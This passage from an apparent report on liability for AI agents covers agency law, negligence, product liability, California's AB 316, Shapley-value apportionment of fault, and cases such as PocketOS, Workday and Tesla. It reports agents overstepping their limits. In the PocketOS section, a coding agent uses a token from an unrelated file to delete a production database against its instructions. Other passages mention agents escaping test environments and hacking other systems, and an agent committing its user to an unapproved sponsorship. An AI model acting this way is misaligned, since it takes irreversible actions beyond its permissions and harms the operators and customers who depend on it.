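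Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its results suggest that this review will achieve little unless such changes are rare enough to get the reviewer's full attention. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual requests, so people do seem to engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. But they may reject a plan because it is slow or inelegant, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

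Another approach is to make the reviewer think before seeing the machine's answer. Green discusses such methods under the name "cognitive forcing". For example, a hospital could ask the pharmacist to enter the strength a ward needs before the screen shows what the agent wants to order.

For pilots, Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts during unstable approaches, which they think could improve go-around decisions more than any other single measure. They also want airlines to set compliance targets and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They had not yet measured the effect of these changes.

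After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its test cars so that the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed available while the software was driving. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, whether or not the operator was looking.

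## How existing law reaches the people behind an agent

Nobody can sue an AI agent under present law, so a claimant needs a legal rule that connects the agent's actions to a person or company. The main candidates are agency law, negligence and product liability, which require proof of different things and don't all reach the same defendants.

### Is an AI agent a legal agent?

Under agency law, whether one person's acts count as another's depends largely on authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant whose boss hands over an urgent document at 3 p.m. and says only that it must reach an office in a city 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although the postal service would have charged $75. The boss never mentioned FedEx, but the assistant could reasonably believe that the instruction covered it. The assistant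 therefore had implied authority, and the boss has to pay.

An agent who exceeds their actual authority can still bind the principal. If the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorised to make a deal, the agent has apparent authority and the principal must honour the deal. Without this rule, a business could keep its agents' profitable contracts and disown the rest.

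Some lawyers would extend these rules to software. *The Phantom Agent* treats AI systems as agents without personhood, whose conduct the law can attribute to identifiable people through agency law and employers' liability for their employees.

Deborah DeMott, the reporter for the Restatement (Third) of Agency, disagrees in a 2026 article. According to *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026), DeMott regards an agentic system as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and as the legal agent of neither. However independently software operates, it can't consent to an agency relationship, owe the principal loyalty or pay for losses from its own assets.

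Kolt (2026) and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, by Desai and Riedl, draw on agency law, but they are closer to DeMott than this suggests. Kolt uses it to identify problems and possible rules, and says he isn't concerned with applying it directly to AI agents. Desai and Riedl use it as a list of harms and look for technical ways to avoid them. For example, a human agent who conceals the principal's existence is personally liable on the contract, and so has a reason to disclose it. Personal liability can't deter software, so the other party needs another way to identify the principal, such as requiring a credential.

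The disagreement matters most when an agent does something its principal didn't want. The table applies both views to a hospital whose purchasing agent has a limit of $5,000 per order.

| Event | If the software is a legal agent | If the software is the hospital's instrument |
|---|---|---|
| It orders $60,000 of heparin | The order binds the hospital only if the wholesaler reasonably believed the agent had authority | The order is the hospital's own, subject to the usual rules on mistakes in contracts |
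| Its wrong order injures a patient | The hospital might have to pay without being at fault, if the software counts as an employee and has committed a wrong | The patient has to prove that a person or company was at fault, or that a product was defective |
| It reads a recall notice that no employee sees | The law may treat the hospital as knowing about the recall | The patient has to show that the hospital knew or should have known |

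The first row shows how a principal could argue in its defence that its agent exceeded its authority. If the wholesaler had received a delegation token stating the $5,000 limit, it couldn't reasonably have believed that the agent was allowed to spend $60,000. This defence seems fair, because the wholesaler could have refused the order.

The defence is more troubling when the victim is a patient, who never saw the limit and had no chance to refuse. An employer generally isn't liable for harm that an employee causes outside the scope of the job. A hospital might similarly argue that it never authorised an order at ten times the intended strength. Kolt quotes a warning that a naive use of agency law would let operators avoid liability by failing to control their programs, because a principal's liability depends on its control over the agent.

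DeMott argues that a company can't defend itself by saying that a tool exceeded its authority, because a tool has none. DeMott still thinks apparent authority could help outsiders who deal with a tool that a company presents as its representative. Mik replies that this may be redundant, since a company is liable for its tools anyway.

Mik seems right about contracts and public statements, but not about every injury. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness even if it chose and supervised the employee well, while someone who uses a tool usually has to pay only if they were careless themselves. DeMott's view fits current law better, but under it the patient has no claim if nobody was at fault and no product was defective.

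Often, however, a human has been careless. If the procurement officer approved the heparin order without reading it, the hospital is vicariously liable for the officer's negligence, whatever the software's legal status.

Treating software as a legal agent would also raise the question of what it knows. Agency law can treat a principal as knowing facts that its agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. DeMott thinks this could simplify litigation over opaque systems. Mik is wary because the rule assumes knowledge in a human mind, and it is hard to establish what a neural network contains. The rule would be easier to apply to a recall notice in the agent's log than to a fact somewhere in the model's training data.

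### When a company's AI misleads people

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the passenger won without any ruling that the chatbot was a legal agent. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. This defence would have been weak even if a human representative had given the information, because companies are often liable for what their staff tell customers.

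The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website. It found in 2024 that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to many chatbots. The decision also supports one of Mik's objections to DeMott, which is that apparent authority depends on the customer seeing two parties, a principal and an agent, while someone using a shop's chatbot may see only the shop.

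A German court took a similar approach in 2026 to Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. According to shyanming's *Agency Is Not a Metaphor*, the court ruled that the summaries are Google's own speech, not a neutral relay of other people's words, so Google is responsible if they mislead or defame.

The company can still win. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over false claims ChatGPT made about him to a journalist. The journalist recognised within about an hour and a half that they were false, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. A claimant still has to prove every element of the wrong, even when nobody disputes whose system produced the words.

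The law is less clear when a consumer's own agent deals with a business. FKKS's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's analysis, asks whether a consumer has had notice of a website's terms, or agreed to them, if only the agent saw them. The answer may depend on how much authority the consumer delegated and what confirmations the agent asked for.

### When the vendor is the agent

A company that supplies AI can be a legal agent even if its software can't. This is the theory behind *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending American case about software for screening job applicants.

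Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, often within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In 2023, he sued Workday instead of the employers. Federal laws against employment discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so Workday could be directly liable if employers had delegated part of their hiring to it.

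In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims, which allege that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. She found that Workday's software, as Mobley described it, took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, a company that only sold a spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty.

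A principal must have a right to control its agent, which is hard to show when an employer can't inspect Workday's proprietary rules or watch them operate. Chang answers that agency law requires only the right of control, even if the principal never uses it. Employers can end the contract, turn features off, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. A hospital could likewise have enough control over a software vendor to be its legal principal but not enough to prevent a bad order, so legal control is a poor test of whether anyone can keep an agent safe.

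Chang would also look at what recruiters do in practice. Under this approach, if recruiters can reject the software's recommendations but almost never do, the vendor has effectively made the decision and is an agent, so having a human approve everything wouldn't protect it from liability. The vendor isn't an agent if recruiters treat a recommendation as one input among several.

The theory would usually not cover developers of open-weight models, because an employer that downloads a model and runs it alone hasn't delegated anything to the developer.

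In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants in the case to pursue the age discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. Workday said its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss claims against the company.

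Workday is now trying to break up the group suing it over its AI hiring software. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November in which Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions. It points out that two companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how to configure them. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

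Workday has also argued that the withdrawal of federal guidance on AI in hiring weakens the case, particularly since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts no longer have to defer to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. Chang replies that the agency theory never depended on such guidance, because it comes from the word "agent" in the statutes and that word's ordinary legal meaning.

California has gone further and written a similar theory into its employment regulations, which since October 2025 have defined an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a function traditionally exercised by the employer, even through an automated system. Workday argues that the state's civil rights laws don't apply in this case, a claim the judge called "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

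A victory for Mobley would do little to help the patient in the heparin case. It would rest on statutes that make an employer's agents directly liable for discrimination, and there may be no equivalent statute for a drug overdose. The patient would probably need a negligence or product liability claim to hold the firm that built the purchasing agent liable.

### Negligence

A patient suing the hospital for negligence could easily establish a duty of care, because hospitals owe one to their patients. To show carelessness, she would point out that the hospital dropped the pharmacist's sign-off without replacing it with another check.

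Negligence law covers decisions made long before the accident. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for harm caused by negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, a hospital could be liable for choosing an untested product, even if the officer on duty did everything right. The patient wouldn't have to show that the software itself was negligent.

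Foreseeability is a harder problem because a defendant is negligent only if some harm was foreseeable, and Kolt doubts that this requirement suits agents whose behaviour is so unpredictable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, observes that the user may not have fully chosen the steps that led to the harm, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen them. Yao separates cases in which the AI is purely a tool from those in which it plans with the user or deviates on its own. Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings can handle the tool cases.

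Courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm rather than the exact sequence of events, so the heparin case is fairly easy. The case would be harder if the purchasing agent had broken into a competitor's computers to find out what the competitor paid for drugs. But even such a break-in is becoming easier to foresee as incidents like the one at Hugging Face become public.

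Evidence about human oversight could have the same effect. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands makes it harder for a deployer to claim that it reasonably relied on someone clicking "approve". A court would still have to consider how similar the experiment's tasks were to the deployer's and what else the deployer had done.

Agency law expects more of agents with special skills, so by analogy an AI agent built for pharmacies should meet a higher standard of care than a general-purpose one doing the same work. Kolt fears that this could discourage well-resourced developers from building specialised agents and leave the market to companies that build less safe ones. A court could avoid this by basing the standard on the task, so that a general-purpose agent used in a pharmacy would have to meet the same standard as a specialised one.

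Negligence is also hard to prove when the hospital, the agent builder and the model provider each hold part of the evidence. Courts can order them to disclose it, but a patient with a modest claim may be unable to afford experts to interpret it. Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a rival supplier that lost sales because of the agent's mistake might recover nothing.

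### Product liability

In product liability cases, American courts look for defects in how a product was made, in its design, or in its instructions and warnings. A hospital's purchasing agent could have a defective design if it doesn't check orders against the approved drug list. Whether software counts as a product has been less settled in the United States.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a state is late, its courts can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. An agent that a hospital started using in November 2026 would probably stay under the previous rules from 1985.

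The agent builder could be liable as the manufacturer of the finished product, and the model provider as the manufacturer of a defective component integrated under the builder's control. Importers and some sellers can be liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU or nobody can identify it. The hospital could count as a manufacturer if it wrote its own agent program or substantially modified the one it bought, but merely using the product doesn't make it liable.

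Under the directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. One wrong order might not be enough to show a defect, because a purchasing agent can be safer than the people it replaced and still make mistakes. But the patient has a much better argument if the product has no check on the strength of a blood thinner.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

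A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect didn't exist when it put the product on the market, but not if the defect came from software updates or a lack of security updates within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. This argument would be difficult to make for a common failure, such as a model producing a wrong product code.

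Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for death, injury, psychological harm, and damage to certain property and data. A company whose systems an agent has broken into would need another legal basis for its claim. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developers don't supply commercially, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable.

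In 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue for negligence. It would have given claimants better access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The patient can use the EU's new rules against the agent builder, but a negligence claim against the hospital still depends on national law.

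### Laws against blaming the AI

Under the State of California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the law as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes.

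The law doesn't by itself make anyone liable. A claimant still has to prove negligence, a product defect or some other wrong. Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity. If the patient sued in California, the hospital couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent, not the hospital, caused the harm, but it could argue that it had tested the agent thoroughly, that nobody could have foreseen the wrong order, and that the builder was more at fault.

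A defendant who is barred from arguing that the agent acted autonomously might still argue that its behaviour was unforeseeable, which a jury could treat as much the same argument. But a defendant who claims this can be questioned about what it tested, what it knew about similar failures and what limits it set, so showing that no human chose the harmful step shouldn't be enough to win.

The law also seems to prevent a defendant from assigning part of the blame to the AI, because the AI isn't a legal person. Any share of fault would have to fall on a human or an organisation.

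Srinivasan (2026) argues that AB 316 assumes a simple chain in which one company develops the AI, another deploys it and a user directs it. When agents from several companies work together, a victim may not know whose agent caused the harm, and banning one defence doesn't help if the victim can't tell whom to sue. Srinivasan therefore wants lawmakers to require systems that can trace an agent's actions before serious harm forces courts to improvise.

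### Regulators

Public authorities can pursue companies without waiting for an injured person to sue. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. On that view, a company that misleads customers through an agent is in the same position as one that misleads them through its website.

The FTC is also investigating companies that develop agents. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and was seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't need a new law about agents. But it would have to show, for example, that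 a company misled customers about its safeguards or exposed them to substantial harm they couldn't reasonably avoid. It also has little power over non-profit organisations, which include many American hospitals.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December. Both had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. Even if they are right, the exemption wouldn't prevent the owners of the hacked systems from suing for negligence.

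## How liability can be made proportional to control

If a court finds a hospital, the firm that built its purchasing agent and the cloud supplier all liable for the same loss, it has to decide how much each of them pays. Under proportional liability, each party's share depends on its controllability, which is how much it could have reduced the expected harm through steps available to it.

### Measuring controllability

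Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. If an agent has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million loss this year, the expected harm is $100,000. A safeguard that lowers the probability to 4% reduces the expected harm to $40,000. That $60,000 reduction is the controllability of the party that could have installed the safeguard, whether or not it did.

The same figure shows whether the party should have installed the safeguard. A party should install a safeguard if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, so this one is required at $40,000 but not at $70,000. American lawyers call this the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank.

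Courts will rarely have such exact figures, but experiments can provide rough ones. Anthropic's test with planted commands suggests that a company relying on human approval alone could cut the risk from such commands to about an eighth by adding an automated check. Courts would also need a value for avoiding deaths and injuries, like the values road agencies use to decide whether a crash barrier is worth building.

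### The PocketOS database deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental and other rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live data its customers depended on. The founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

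The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that its credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to the whole account. Railway's system accepted it and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation.

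The backups on the volume seemed to have gone too, and the most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people were arriving to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote before Railway recovered the data. In Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got everything back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery.

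At least three companies could have made the loss less likely. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it, or kept a recent backup with another company. Crane complains that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the option wasn't obvious when customers created a token. Three of the four kinds of access on Abdelwahab's list are limited by account, workspace or project rather than by type of action, so even a careful customer might have struggled to get a token that could only manage web addresses.

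Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but not one made by a program. It knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee tells a customer who lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, that the grace period covers only the website. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that customers could now undo deletions by programs within 48 hours as well. The change took about a week, which suggests that it cost little. American courts generally don't let a claimant use a later fix to prove negligence, though they may consider it if the defendant says the fix wasn't feasible.

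Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop destructive actions. Crane says the agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Such explanations are weak evidence of why a model acted, but the written instructions didn't stop the deletion.

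### Dividing the loss among three parties

A simplified version of the case, with invented figures, shows how a court could turn these options into shares of liability. Without safeguards, there is a 10% chance of a $1 million loss. Each party has one safeguard, which multiplies that probability by a fixed factor.

| Party | Safeguard | Probability multiplied by | Expected harm with this safeguard alone |
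|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Keep powerful tokens away from the agent | 0.4 | $40,000 |
| Cloud provider | Delay every deletion by 48 hours | 0.5 | $50,000 |
| Agent maker | Block destructive commands until a person approves them | 0.6 | $60,000 |

With all three safeguards, the probability falls to 10% × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2%, and the expected harm to $12,000. Together, the parties could have prevented $88,000 of the original $100,000.

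It isn't obvious how much of the $88,000 to attribute to each of them, because the safeguards overlap. The deployer's safeguard prevents $60,000 of expected harm if it is the only one, but only $18,000 if the other two are already in place. The three safeguards add up to $150,000 if each is counted as the only one and $38,000 if each is counted as the last one added, so neither method gives shares that total $88,000.

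The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, solves this by averaging over every order in which the safeguards could be added one at a time. A safeguard's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it reduces the expected harm. With three safeguards, there are six orders to average over.

| Order | Deployer | Cloud provider | Agent maker |
|---|---|---|---|
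| Deployer, cloud provider, agent maker | $60,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Deployer, agent maker, cloud provider | $60,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 |
| Cloud provider, deployer, agent maker | $30,000 | $50,000 | $8,000 |
| Cloud provider, agent maker, deployer | $18,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Agent maker, deployer, cloud provider | $36,000 | $12,000 | $40,000 |
| Agent maker, cloud provider, deployer | $18,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
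| Average | $37,000 | $29,000 | $22,000 |

Dividing each average by $88,000 gives shares of about 42% for the deployer, 33% for the cloud provider and 25% for the agent maker. If the accident happens, they would pay roughly $420,000, $330,000 and $250,000.

The case for using the Shapley value is that it is the division of liability that meets a few simple conditions of fairness. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, which applies it to companies that fixed prices together, lists several. For example, two firms whose membership had the same effect on the harm should pay the same, a firm that made no difference should pay nothing, and the shares shouldn't depend on whether a court handles several losses together or separately.

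*How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) applies the method to damage that several wrongdoers caused together. It defines a division as acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, and shows that weighted versions of the Shapley value produce such divisions. In the example, no party or pair of parties is charged for more harm than it could have prevented by itself. A court can use the weights to account for misconduct as well as causation, so a cloud provider that had ignored repeated warnings could pay more than 33%.

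Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that this method matches what American courts are already supposed to do. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law on civil wrongs, a court first divides the damage by causation and then by responsibility. A judge could follow the same reasoning without calculating anything, but the calculation makes it easier to see which assumption the parties dispute.

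### Why fair shares can give weak incentives

Shares of liability that are fair after an accident may not give anyone enough reason to prevent it. Suppose the other two safeguards are absent, and the deployer's safeguard would cost $40,000 and prevent $60,000 of expected harm. The deployer should therefore install it.

If the deployer is strictly liable for 42% of any loss, its expected liability is about $42,000 without the safeguard and $17,000 with it. The safeguard saves the deployer only about $25,000, so a deployer that cares only about money will not spend $40,000 on it. The other $35,000 of the benefit goes to the cloud provider and the agent maker. Changing the percentages wouldn't solve this, because the shares add up to 100% and raising one party's share lowers another's.

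If three parties each had to pay for the whole of a $1 million loss, each would have the full incentive to prevent it, but together they would pay $3 million. The extra $2 million would have to go to someone other than the victim, who might otherwise profit from being harmed.

A negligence rule works better. A deployer that omits a safeguard it should have installed is negligent and pays its 42% share, which has an expected cost of about $42,000. If it installs the safeguard, it spends $40,000 and owes nothing even if an accident happens, so installing the safeguard is now slightly cheaper than omitting it.

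The margin is narrow, because at a price of $45,000 the deployer would save money by omitting the safeguard and paying its share of the loss, even though the safeguard would still be worth having. The deployer has a much stronger incentive to adopt the safeguard when nobody else was careless. If the other two safeguards had been too expensive for reasonable care to require, a deployer that omitted its own would be the only negligent party and would have to pay for the whole loss, an expected $100,000.

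Work on the economics of accidents by Steven Shavell, and later by Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz in 1989, showed that dividing strict liability among several parties weakens each one's incentive to take care. A negligence rule can give all of them the right incentive if courts set the standard of care correctly and every party can pay the damages it owes.

To set the standard correctly, a court must consider the safeguards together. Suppose the cloud provider could have added its 48-hour delay for $10,000.

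| Safeguards in place | Cost of safeguards | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Deployer's only | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Cloud provider's only | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Both | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |

The delay on its own is the best of these arrangements. Once the cloud provider has added it, the deployer's safeguard prevents only $30,000 of harm and is no longer worth its $40,000 cost. A court that looked only at the deployer might require the safeguard, even though the cloud provider could have made it unnecessary for a quarter of the cost. But a deployer that knows the delay is missing should still use the safeguard.

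A negligence rule also doesn't cover accidents that happen even though everyone was careful, and there is reason to make the deployer of a high-stakes agent pay for those too. The deployer could be strictly liable for the whole loss, so that the victim has to find only one company. The deployer could then recover a share from any other party that omitted a safeguard it should have installed. If the other parties had taken all the precautions they should have, the deployer would bear all the remaining risk and have a strong incentive to reduce it.

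Contracts can undo this division. Suppliers often cap their customers' claims at roughly the fees those customers have paid. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) notes that companies at the end of the supply chain often carry most of the legal burden because they had little bargaining power. Such a cap doesn't normally bind an injured patient, who never agreed to it, but it can leave the deployer paying for harm that its supplier could have prevented more cheaply.

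### Autonomy levels and interaction logs

The schemes that lawmakers and scholars have proposed for AI agents all use simpler signs of who had control, instead of calculating shares of liability in this way.

Interface bases liability on how autonomous the agent is. The autonomy level depends on how open-ended the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and what outside systems the agent can reach. Users are broadly in charge at levels 1 to 3, and liability moves towards developers at levels 4 and 5. Interface suggests that strict liability might suit level 5, and perhaps level 4 if the agent lacks checks such as sign-off for payments. Developers would then have a reason to build in approval steps and sell agents at a lower autonomy level.

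Autonomy levels are easier for a court to use than probability estimates, although Interface admits that nobody yet has a good way to measure the levels. A more serious problem is that a level describes the agent, while controllability depends on everyone around it. If Railway had delayed the deletion by 48 hours, the PocketOS agent would have had the same level of autonomy, but PocketOS could have clicked "undo". But Interface places a lot of weight on the company that can best prevent the harm, so a court could start from the level and adjust for safeguards elsewhere.

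Under Yao's approach, a court works from the log of the user's interaction with the agent. It identifies the harmful step and asks whether a person set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that goal to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent did something irreversible, legally significant or harmful to others without asking for confirmation.

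In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The organisers threatened to bar him after he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship served Heyneman's goal, but he had never approved it. Yao compares him to a client who hires an independent contractor and doesn't control how the work is done. Liability should therefore fall mainly on whoever let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit or a confirmation step, unless Heyneman had knowingly given it that power.

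The PocketOS deletion looks similar. The agent was trying to finish its assigned task, but it chose a destructive method and didn't ask first. Under Yao's approach, a court would look at the missing confirmation step, which both Cursor and Railway could have provided.

If the agent replaces the user's goal with one of its own, Yao would release the user from all liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. This goes too far for high-stakes deployments, because a hospital that can't prevent its agent from forming a strange goal can still decide whether the agent has access to the pharmacy account. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* errs in the opposite direction by giving the agent's owner the ultimate responsibility. It also says that a tool's terms and conditions pass responsibility for safe use to the user, though it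 acknowledges that people often agree to such terms with little thought.

The company most likely to be liable often controls the log, so it has a reason to keep a poor one. Yao has a good answer to this problem. Courts could treat a missing or selective log as a sign of defective design and require the company that controlled it to prove it wasn't at fault. The same rule would help in assessing controllability, since the victim can't estimate how much a safeguard would have helped without knowing what the agent did.

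### Britain's rules for self-driving vehicles

British law on self-driving vehicles is a clear example of liability moving with control. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove who was at fault or wait while companies argue about it.

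The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mainly covers offences and safety regulation. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. The company that had the vehicle authorised as self-driving is answerable to the regulator instead. The car can signal the person to take over, but it must give them enough time to do so, and they become responsible for the driving again only after that time has passed.

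This avoids much of what went wrong in the Uber crash in Tempe, where an operator took the legal blame for failing at a job that people do badly. It also makes the moment of handover fairly easy to identify. Liability for an agent could work similarly. For example, the builder might be responsible for a purchase until the agent had shown a pharmacist the product code and strength and allowed reasonable time to check them.

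Britain requires a vehicle to be authorised before anyone can use it as self-driving, but Interface points out that no regulator does this for AI agents. Without such approval, the user has to judge whether an agent is safe enough, so there is less reason to release them from liability. When Interface was writing in April 2025, nobody was using self-driving cars on British roads under the 2024 Act, so there was little evidence of how well the Act works.

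### How a jury divided responsibility for a Tesla crash

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that required his attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

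In August 2025, a jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible for a crash involving Autopilot and Tesla 33% responsible. According to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), this was the first time an American jury had held Tesla liable for an Autopilot crash. McGee wasn't a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025).

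The claimants' case against Tesla was essentially about controllability. They named three safeguards Tesla had left out: a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups in support of Tesla, replies that these safeguards weren't standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. And braking for obstacles beside the road could make a car stop for things that aren't there and cause a collision behind it.

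The point about false braking is relevant to whether the manufacturer should have included that safeguard, because any harm a safeguard causes counts against it. The point about industry practice is less convincing, because a whole industry can omit a worthwhile precaution, as cloud providers might with delayed deletion. Florida law does require courts to judge a design by the knowledge available when the manufacturer made the product, which is fair, since a company can't install a safeguard that nobody knows how to build.

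The jury didn't have to explain how it reached 33%. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, so Tesla owes about 74% of the combined $329 million, although the jury found it only a third responsible. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so they needn't match a party's share of the harm, and they can easily make the total it owes disproportionate to that share, however carefully the jury divided responsibility.

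The shares also matter more when the victim is partly responsible. According to Marquette University Law School, most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% responsible would recover nothing, so in those states the finding that cost Tesla $42.6 million would have cost it nothing if McGee had been the one suing. The same rule would matter if PocketOS sued Railway for its own losses. If PocketOS were 42% responsible, it could still recover the rest of its loss in most states, but at 60% it would usually get nothing. Its customers could claim in either case if they had a legal basis.

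The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

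### Giving up control to avoid liability

If liability depends on control, a company might try to avoid liability by giving up control. In the simplified case, the agent maker could redesign its product so that it can no longer block destructive commands. If the court counted only the control each party had at the time of the accident, the agent maker's share would fall from 25% to zero, while the deployer's would rise to about 56% and the cloud provider's to 44%. The agent maker would save money, but the lowest achievable expected harm would rise from $12,000 to $20,000.

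A court can prevent this by counting control that a party should have kept. It would ask what the agent maker could have done when it chose the design, and whether keeping the block would have been worth the cost. If so, the maker's share stays at 25%. The same reasoning applies to a company that never acquires control, so a cloud provider shouldn't owe less than its competitors just because it decided not to monitor anything.

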